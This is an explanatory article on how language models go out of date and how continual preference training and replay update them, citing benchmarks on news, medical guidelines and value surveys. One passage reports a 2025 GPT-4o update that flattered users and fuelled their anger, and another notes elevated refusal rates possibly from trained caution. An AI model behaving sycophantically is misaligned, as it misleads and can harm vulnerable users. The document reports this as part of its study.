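# Temporal misalignment and continual preference alignment of language models

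## What goes out of date in a trained language model, and what updating it can damage

A language model learns from documents and human judgments collected up to some date, but people go on using it for months or years afterward. Temporal misalignment occurs when the training data come from one period and the model is used or tested in another. The familiar symptom is a wrong answer about recent events. The model's behaviour can also become outdated, including which requests it refuses and what tone it takes, because it learned this from human judgments too, and those change. In continual preference alignment, the developer keeps the model up to date by training it on successive sets of preferences, while trying to preserve the earlier behaviour that people still want. However, new training tends to damage what the model learned before, only some of which should be discarded.

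### Where the dates come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The model learns grammar and facts together at this stage. The training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the pretraining data.

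A model's knowledge cutoff is less sharp than the single date its developer publishes. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. They found two such dates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025. The first may come from a later phase of training on a sparser selection of text, though Pęzik and colleagues could only infer this from the outside. The model also declined 29% of the questions in the first period and 47% in the second, so part of the first drop may reflect trained caution rather than missing knowledge.

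A language model learns how to behave in the later stages of training. After pretraining alone, it continues a text and does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow them reliably, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means they continued its training on this much smaller, chosen set. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

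Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labelers and themselves. The labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They also made their judgments at a particular time, under the written instructions of that time, so the model's behavior reflects a date that can differ from that of its pretraining text. In the model card for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave a cutoff of September 2022 for its chat models' pretraining text and reported that some of the tuning data was as recent as July 2023.

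### Four kinds of change

Facts are the clearest example of what goes out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The European Union had adopted that limit in February 2024, months after the model's likely training cutoff of October 2023. The model used higher, less protective American thresholds without signalling uncertainty. The example is imperfect because a European limit does not replace an American one, but the answer would have been bad advice for a European employer. Accuracy generally declines after the cutoff, and a search tool helps only when the model identifies the question as date-dependent.

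Social norms, a community's shared ideas about what is acceptable, change over time. "Handicapped" was an ordinary word in official English a few decades ago, but many readers now find it offensive. A model trained mostly on older text can offend them by using the word as that text does. The norm changed on no clear date, and people disagreed about it while it was changing.

Users' standards for answers can change even when facts and norms do not. OpenAI (2026) reported in its release notes that it had shortened the time one of its ChatGPT models spent reasoning because users preferred faster responses, but the notes do not show that this preference was new. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) provides better evidence of change, reporting that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. A breezy,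 agreeable reply may suit someone drafting an invitation but serve a person in distress badly.

Guidelines, the developer's written rules for how a model should respond, change by decision on a known date. OpenAI publishes its guidelines in the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that placed more emphasis on customization and intellectual freedom. Smaller pieces of guidance can also become outdated. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but newer models learn to do this in training anyway. OpenAI usually writes the document for a point zero to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind the revisions.

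According to *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), developers update a model's facts through further pretraining, and its values and preferences through alignment, the preference training at the end. In the paper's comparison of methods, retrieval (letting the model look things up in outside documents) can supply new facts but cannot change values or preferences. Updating those therefore depends on preference training.

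### How preference training works

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers response $A$ to response $B$ for the prompt $x$. The rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are numbers for how good each response is. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. To train a reward model, the developer searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

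Time appears nowhere in this formula. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that the standard methods therefore treat a real change of preference as noise in the labels. Suppose that half the judgments on a prompt date from 2022 and favour $A$, and the other half date from 2026 and favour $B$. The best-fitting reward difference is zero, which describes the judges of neither year. (Their remedy is to give recent pairs more weight.)

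RLHF then trains the language model against the reward model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lightly adapted, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, with parameters $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{X}$ and responses $y$ that the policy produces. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier model, normally the one produced by fine-tuning on written answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is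 the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of response it was trained on. Without a restraint, the policy can drift towards odd responses that score well but read badly, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also preserves some of the model's earlier behaviour, and this role matters more in continual training. But it applies only to prompts in the current training set. If that set has no prompts for poems, the objective doesn't directly measure how training changes the model's poems.

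Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

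$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,A,B)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,A) - s_\theta(x,B)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, where $A$ is now the preferred response and $B$ the rejected one. The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the expression for the reward without the $Z(x)$ term and with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. There is no separate KL term because the reference model in the denominator of the score already serves the same purpose. For a second round of training, perhaps years later, the developer has to choose a reference model, and the new policy stays tied to that model's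 outdated behavior as well as its good behavior.

### Forgetting and replay

Forgetting is the loss of learned behaviour through later training. Researchers measure it as a model's score on a task just after training on that task, minus its score on the same task after later training. If a model picks the preferred response in 82 of 100 test pairs after its first round of preference training, and in 70 of the same 100 after the second, forgetting is 12 points. A negative result means the later training improved the score.

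Not all published figures use this definition. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, measures the drop from the highest score the model reached on the task before the last stage. If the model above had scored 85 after the second round and 70 after a third, the survey's measure would give 15 points, while the simpler one would give 12.

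Meta encountered forgetting while training its Llama 2 chat model. It trained successive versions, each on the best answers from the previous one, and found that the third was worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines, an unintended change. Meta then added top-scoring answers from all the earlier versions to the training set. *Llama 2* reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures.

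Their fix is an instance of replay, the mixing of some earlier data into later training. Ouyang and colleagues had used an early form of it for InstructGPT. RLHF made that model worse at several standard tests of reading and translation, and mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced the decline without lowering the labelers' ratings. In general, the developer adds the loss on stored examples, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss on new ones. Chen and colleagues conclude from several studies of continued pretraining that a 5 to 15% share of earlier material consistently preserves general abilities. Replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which privacy rules may forbid. With preference data, it also reteaches old judgments, including any that people no longer hold.

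Updating one training stage can also damage what another stage taught. Wu and colleagues warn that resuming pretraining on a finished assistant to refresh its facts may weaken its ability to follow instructions. An update can also make a model behave worse without visibly reducing its performance on old tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard evaluations had generally looked good, since none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update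 three days after completing the release. It had already changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to soften much of the effect in the meantime. Some behaviour can therefore be changed without retraining, a possibility that Wu and colleagues' division by training stage leaves out.

### When a loss is the point

A forgetting score assumes that the old test is still right. Take a test of 100 preference pairs written under a developer's first guidelines, on which a model scores 90. The developer then revises the guidelines, and for 20 of the pairs the response that used to be wrong is now the right one. Before the revision the model had answered 72 of the 80 unaffected pairs correctly and 18 of the other 20. Here are three invented results of further training:

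| Result of further training | Correct on the 80 unaffected pairs | Old answer on the 20 reversed pairs | Score on the old test | Forgetting | Score on the revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the revision, keeps the rest | 72 | 2 | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Does not change | 72 | 18 | 90 | 0 | 74 |
| Misses the revision, loses other behaviour | 56 | 18 | 74 | 16 | 58 |

The first and third models have the same forgetting score, although one did everything the developer wanted and the other did nothing right. The model with a perfect score of zero ignored the revision. Using the measure for changing preferences requires splitting the old test into items that still hold and items that don't, and reporting a separate score for each group.

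A related effect appears in OpenAI's comparison of how well its successive models comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI judged the older models against policies newer than those in force when it trained them. It believes the rising scores mostly reflect real improvement but acknowledges that this mismatch contributed slightly.

The same division between old behaviour to keep and old behaviour to drop has to enter the training itself. Chen and colleagues write continual alignment in a general form, again as a loss to make small:

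$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

The first term is the loss on the preferences of the current stage $t$, such as the DPO loss. $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ departs from the earlier policies $\pi_{<t}$, for example a KL penalty with last year's model as the reference. $\mathcal{M}_{<t}$ is an optional term for a memory of earlier preferences. The survey does not specify its form, but the minus sign makes sense if it is a score that rises as the model agrees better with the stored preferences. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the penalty and the memory term count. With both at zero, the developer trains only on the new preferences. A very large $\lambda$ produces the second model in the table, which does not change at all.

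No value of $\lambda$ by itself reliably produces the first model. The penalty would have to apply to the 80 pairs and not to the 20, so somebody must decide which pairs belong to which group before any retention method can work. Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, where behaviour that used to comply gets worse, from alignment conflict, where two norms that apply at the same time are incompatible. They find that most current methods deal only with forgetting. The open decisions include how far new preferences should override old ones, whether safety rules should outrank local preferences, and what to do when communities differ. Chen and colleagues see promise in storing safety constraints in frozen layers and updating only small added modules for helpfulness. Freezing would protect a safety rule from accidental damage, but it would also make it harder for a developer to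 revise the rule later.

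## Language models tested on text and facts from after their training period

Dated text gives a simpler test of whether a model is out of date than human preferences do, because the next word of an article or the name of an office-holder is on record, and nobody has to judge which of two responses is better. Two studies established the main ways of measuring how performance declines. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models predict articles written after their training data ends. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) measured the decline on practical tasks such as classifying tweets.

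### Predicting later articles

Researchers usually split text at random into training and test sets, so both cover the same years. Lazaridou and colleagues instead split theirs by date, training a model on documents up to September 2017 and testing it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand for each month. Some months have longer documents, which raises the error whatever the model's age, so they also trained a control model of the same design on the same amount of text, including other documents from 2018 and 2019.

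They compared the two models by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives the actual word $w_i$, given the words before it, and $N$ is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

On one news collection, the older model's perplexity was 22.45, 6% worse than the control's 21.11. The gap was 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection, and on all three it widened as the test months moved further from the training period. The control had a bigger advantage on the larger news collection, where 35% of its training documents came from the test years, compared with 6% on the smaller one. The percentages therefore do not show which kind of text changes fastest.

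Within the news, predictions of text about politics and sport worsened faster than those of text about lifestyle, and predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were new or newly common in 2018 and 2019, such as "Novichok". Perplexity on these words was about 110. It was 695 at a word's first appearance in a document but only 76 at its second if the first was still in the model's context window, because the model could copy it. A current document in the prompt can therefore make up for some of the knowledge a model lacks.

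The older model also did badly on terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", around which public attitudes had shifted. This is the closest the studies in this section come to testing social norms, but the test still measures word prediction. Because the evidence here concerns facts and language, it does not show that a model's values become outdated. Showing that would require a comparison with dated records of what people valued.

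Making the model 60% larger lowered its perplexity by 5.5% but did not significantly slow its decline on newer text. On text from the end of 2019, the smaller control model, which was trained on more recent data, did better than the larger model trained on older data. Both had under half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models people use now, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

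Lazaridou and colleagues got better results with continual updating, which adjusted the older model's parameters slightly as each new document arrived. On scientific abstracts, this cut perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38, but on the smaller news collection only from 22.45 to 22.17. The updated model also got worse at predicting older text.

### Why tweets aged faster than restaurant reviews

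Luu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. They ran more than 500 experiments on eight tasks, using tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. For each comparison they kept the test set fixed and changed only the period of the training examples, with the same number of examples each time. To summarise the results they defined

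$$D(t' \to t) = -\,(S_{t'\to t} - S_{t\to t})\times \mathrm{sign}(t'-t)$$

where $S_{t'\to t}$ is the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$. The sign term makes a shortfall negative when the training data are too old and positive when they are too new. A line fitted through these values then slopes upward if performance falls in both directions, and its slope, averaged over test periods, is the number of points lost per year.

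The steepest loss came in guessing from a single tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat. The scores are F1 scores, which run up to 100 and combine how many true cases a model finds with how many of its guesses are right. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on labels from 2015 scored 48.4 and one trained on labels from 2020 scored 78.0, a loss of 29.6 points over five years, or 5.9 a year. On tweets from 2015, the model with 2020 labels scored 45.8 and the one with 2015 labels scored 91.4, a loss of 9.1 points a year. The average loss across all the years was 7.72 points a year. Luu and colleagues report a loss of up to 40 points over five years, but the loss of about 30 points from old labels to new tweets is more relevant to someone who trains a classifier today and uses it later.

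Models' scores for identifying which of three outlets had published a news article fell by 5.46 points a year, while their scores for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review fell by only 0.26. The vocabulary of the reviews barely changed between years but shifted considerably in most of the other domains, since words for a good meal stay in use longer than the names and issues that indicate a politician's party.

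The kind of text only partly explains the drop in performance. On the task of deciding whether a name in a tweet refers to a person, an organisation or a place, performance fell by just 0.96 points a year, although the tweets changed as fast as any text in the study. In the political task, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that had learned to guess "Republican" when in doubt would lose points even if nobody's language changed. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

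One remedy is to continue GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from the target year before fine-tuning it on the old labels. For the political task, this raised the score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, recovering 2.4 of the 29.6 points lost. In a task that sorts scientific terms by type, the date of the extra text hardly mattered. A model fine-tuned on labels from 1980–1999 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010–2016. Further pretraining on abstracts from the later period raised this to 66.8, and abstracts from the earlier period raised it to 66.4, so almost all the gain came from training on more scientific text. Fine-tuning on new labels was much more effective, though new labels cost more to collect.

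### A sharp boundary or a slope

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested whether models' accuracy holds steady up to their training cutoff and then drops, as it would if their knowledge simply stopped there. It used 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024, taken from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news. Each question is phrased as a forecast, such as which streaming service would carry a certain film by May 2024. Questions about events before the cutoff test what a model remembers, while questions about later events test whether it can predict.

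On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by an average of 4.23% per year before its April 2023 cutoff and 18.54% per year after it, which seems to fit the expected pattern. On true-or-false questions, its accuracy fell faster before the cutoff (5.83% per year) than after it (1.96%). By then GPT-4 was answering only about 57% to 60% of the true-or-false questions correctly, when guessing would get 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started from a higher level, declined faster after its cutoff on both types of question.

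Accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, including some with cutoffs years later. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data overrepresents text from before that date. The questions themselves may also have changed at that point, because September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which summarised the articles and filtered the questions for most of the benchmark. A control model trained on the later news, like the one in *Mind the Gap*, would help separate the two explanations, but Daily Oracle has none.

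Pęzik and colleagues found two drops in the quality of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, which further complicates the idea of a single boundary. Grok 4, from xAI, instead answered well until late 2024 and then declined abruptly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had one boundary, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff its developer declared. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021.

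At least eleven models from nine companies show a first drop in the second half of February 2023. If such drops marked stages of training, we would expect their dates to differ between developers. A shared source of web text or slightly harder questions after that date could explain the coincidence. Grok 4's good results show that the later questions were still answerable, but a small rise in difficulty might affect weaker models more.

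Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from revisions to clinical guidelines. The options include the current treatment recommendation, the one it replaced, and "I don't know". Models chose the current recommendation less often the more recent it was, and accuracy fell roughly linearly, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that training data contain fewer mentions of newer guidance, while other authors have been citing and repeating older guidance for years.

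This is consistent with the sharp boundaries in Grok 4 and similar models, because the questions differ. Pęzik and colleagues chose events that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. A new treatment guideline usually follows published trials, so a model's training data may include the evidence but not the guideline. The model may also pick the right option by medical reasoning.

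A model can also know the current recommendation without knowing when it applied. When questions asked for the older guideline by year, models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. Guan and colleagues then asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases. A doctor could not rely on its answer about whether a treatment from ten years ago was correct at the time.

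### Why a model answers from an earlier year

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data includes the newer fact. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2's answers with the facts of each year. The answers best matched the facts of 2019, although the model's training cutoff was in 2022.

Suppose a football club replaced its manager in 2021. Web text collected in 2022 would contain years of match reports naming the old manager and a few months of reports naming the new one. If a question about the club's manager does not specify a date, it is unclear which name to use, and the old name appears more often in the text. To measure this problem, Zhao and colleagues built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023.

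They then fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer as of a target year. For each training question, they sampled ten answers from the model with the target year in the prompt and compared them with the correct answer for that year. They kept the 5,000 questions on which the model's answers came closest, and fine-tuned it on these questions with no date in the wording. They wanted to change which of its known answers the model gave, without teaching it new facts.

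Fine-tuning towards 2022 raised the model's F1 score for that year, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 17.2 to 27.9. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer against the year it fitted best, and this score barely changed, from 55.9 to 55.4. The model was about as likely as before to give an answer that had once been true, but more of its answers were true in 2022. Training on answers from random years did not have this effect.

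Adding "as of year 2022" and five worked examples to the prompt did almost as well, scoring 27.4 without any training. Even with the better method, most of the model's answers for 2022 were still wrong. Zhao and colleagues call their method "temporal alignment", by which they mean matching a model's facts to a year, not its behaviour to anyone's preferences.

Their results also show what happens when the answer key is out of date. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 towards 2021 and another towards 2022, and scored both against the answers for each year:

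| Copy of Llama 2 | Score with the 2021 answer key | Score with the 2022 answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned towards 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 |

An evaluator still using the 2021 answer key in 2022 would have chosen the wrong copy, because they would have marked outdated answers right and current ones wrong wherever the facts had changed. Standard test sets also reflect the facts of a particular time, even when nobody states the date. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a widely used question set, its answers shifted towards those that were correct in 2017.

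### Adding new text month by month

Choosing the right year among known facts does not give a model facts it never read. Developers can add those by continuing pretraining on new text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to do this in over 150 experiments, mostly on models with 3 billion parameters. The experiments revealed 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to a model one at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024.

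In the longer runs, the model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion in each later month. The main choice was how to divide each later month's tokens between new text and replayed text from earlier months. One rule gave half to the current month and spread the other half evenly over all earlier months. Another gave every month so far an equal share, so by the last month only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens would be new.

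With no replay, models did well on the current month's web pages but forgot much of what they had learned from pages more than a few years old. Equal shares preserved performance on the old pages but made it considerably worse on the newest. The half-and-half rule worked best overall when Li and colleagues combined it with gradually reducing, from month to month, how far each training step could change the parameters.

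Retraining from scratch about every two years produced seven models and used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. The continually updated model used 440 billion tokens, or 2.6 times less computation, and nearly matched the retrained series in perplexity across all months. The reduction would be smaller for a developer who retrained less often. Some differences between updating and retraining remained on particular subjects.

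Li and colleagues also tried replacing replay with either a KL penalty that used the previous month's model as the reference or a penalty on changes to the parameters that mattered most for older text. Neither prevented forgetting well enough to match the retrained models. These models had no preference training, so the experiment did not test how well such penalties would protect earlier preferences.

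Forgetting older material did not always harm the models. Replay made them worse at predicting recent answers on Stack Overflow, a programming question site, and recent documentation for PyTorch, a library for building AI systems. Both change quickly, and old pages can describe code that no longer works. Replay still helped with mathematics questions and with NumPy, a more stable library for numerical work. Using the same share of old data for every subject therefore keeps too much old material in some subjects and too little in others.

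### Looking facts up instead

Two studies tested the best case for retrieval, in which the model receives exactly the document it needs. Lazaridou and colleagues gave 2009 news articles and questions about them to two models, one trained on text ending in 2008 and the other on text ending in 2009. The two models scored the same. Dai and colleagues supplied the article on which each Daily Oracle question was based. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models were still less accurate on later articles.

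Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representation of language is itself out of date, and that retrieval cannot fully replace further pretraining. The earlier test covered a gap of only one year, so a slow decline might not have shown up. But it compared an older model with a newer one on the same questions. Daily Oracle lacks such a comparison, so its decline could also come from later questions being harder to answer from their articles.

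In practice, a system must first find the right document. When Dai and colleagues limited the search to articles from before Llama 3 8B's cutoff, the model sometimes did worse than with no articles. On the medical questions, a set of search tools called ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and on superseded ones from 37.7% to 51.9%. Another system, Biomni, lowered GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines to 76.6%. Guan and colleagues describe a case where the search found the correct guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

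Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested retrieval and further training on the same benchmark, which follows real events through dated evidence. Neither was a clear solution. Plain retrieval and several of the training methods had trouble with changing facts, and the problems included forgetting and answers that were inconsistent over time. They propose Chronos, a retrieval method that needs no additional training. It arranges the retrieved documents into a graph of how an event developed, which gives the model the order of the reports.

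## Language models compared with value surveys taken across decades

Repeated opinion surveys supply the dated record of people's values that tests on news articles and facts lack. The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981, in seven rounds called waves, usually with a thousand or more respondents per country. Wave 7, the latest with published results, began in 2017. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) covers one topic a year, such as religion or the role of government, and returns to each about once a decade. (For the centuries before opinion polls, researchers have to rely on sources such as historical text.)

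Both surveys interview new people each time, so they show how a population changed but not which individuals changed their minds. The surveys also have gaps. In Egypt, for example, the WVS has too few answers about homosexuality and abortion to track opinion across all four waves since 1999.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

To compare a model with a survey, researchers usually ask it what percentage of people in a country would choose each answer. They then measure how far its estimate is from the survey result. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, use the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with $K$ evenly spaced options, it is

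$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\big|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\big|$$

where $p$ and $q$ are two sets of answers and $F_p(j)$ is the share of people in $p$ who chose option $j$ or one listed before it. The distance is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when everyone in one set chose the first option and everyone in the other chose the last.

The same formula measures how much a country changed between two surveys. The WVS asked people in Bangladesh whether having the army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country:

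| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first three differences average 25.2 percentage points, so the distance is about 0.25, meaning that opinion moved on average a quarter of the scale towards approval. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that compared only the most common answers would have shown no change. Saha and colleagues report that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted.

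### One question, two years

Their benchmark draws 10,360 temporal pairs from both surveys, covering 72 countries. Each pair compares the earliest and latest available survey results for one question in one country. The model gets two prompts that differ only in the year. A model might fail because it lacks information about the country, so Saha and colleagues first asked every question without a year. For each of six models, they kept the three quarters of question-and-country combinations where this undated estimate was closest to any year's survey result.

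An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result for its year. A model that gave the same estimate for Bangladesh in 1996 and 2018, exactly halfway between the two results, would be about 0.126 from each and fail both times. A single estimate can pass for both years only if the two results are no more than 0.20 apart. The test therefore gets harder as the shift in opinion grows, so lower scores for countries that changed more do not by themselves show that models know less about those countries.

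A useful comparison is to submit each model's undated estimate for both years. The table gives the range across the six models:

| Shift between the two surveys | Both years accurate, with the year in the prompt | Both years accurate, reusing the undated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 (stable) | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| 0.03 to 0.10 (moderate) | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 (strong) | 23–37% | 16–25% |
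| 0.20 or more (very strong) | 10–20% | 0% |

For small shifts, models did better without a year in the prompt. This comparison somewhat favours the undated estimates, because Saha and colleagues used them to decide which questions to keep. For very strong shifts, the dated estimates succeeded in some cases where a fixed answer cannot, so the models contain some information about change. GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the six, got both years right in 19.5% of these pairs, only the newer year in 38.4%, and only the older year in 27.7%.

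Saha and colleagues also measured how far each model's estimates moved between the two years. Even when opinion had shifted very strongly, the models gave identical estimates for both years in 10% to 33% of pairs. In the other pairs, the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the median movement was only 26% to 40% of what the surveys recorded. The models did not simply predict no change everywhere, since their estimates moved by more than 0.03 in 30% to 36% of pairs on questions where opinion had been stable.

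The errors were largest on political subjects. For WVS questions about democracy and political engagement, the models were accurate for both years in 71% of stable pairs but only 17% of pairs with strong or very strong shifts. For ISSP questions about the family, they were accurate for both years in 40% of pairs with shifts that large. On stable WVS questions, the models did about as well for the Middle East and North Africa as for Western countries. On the larger shifts, they were accurate for both years in 16% of pairs from the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 35% from Western countries. An audit that used only the latest survey could miss this regional gap.

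### Movement on a map of values

Studying questions one at a time can reveal changes that an average would hide, but it does not show whether a society as a whole has shifted. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) combines ten WVS questions to place each of 40 countries on a two-axis map. The first axis runs from traditional to secular values and uses answers about God, abortion, national pride, authority and what children should learn. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. It uses answers about trust, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and national priorities. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

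Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus answered the same questions. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' average distance from the country's latest surveyed position was 0.15 to 0.24 units. Without a country in the prompt, it was 0.49 to 0.62, so the models clearly distinguish one society from another.

The models were worse at reproducing change. Daryani and colleagues asked them about each country in the year of each survey, then divided the distance between a model's first and last positions by the distance the country had moved. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model reproduced half of the change. In the ten countries that had moved fairly steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, the median ratio was 0.45 for Claude, 0.56 for Gemini, 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.68 for Qwen.

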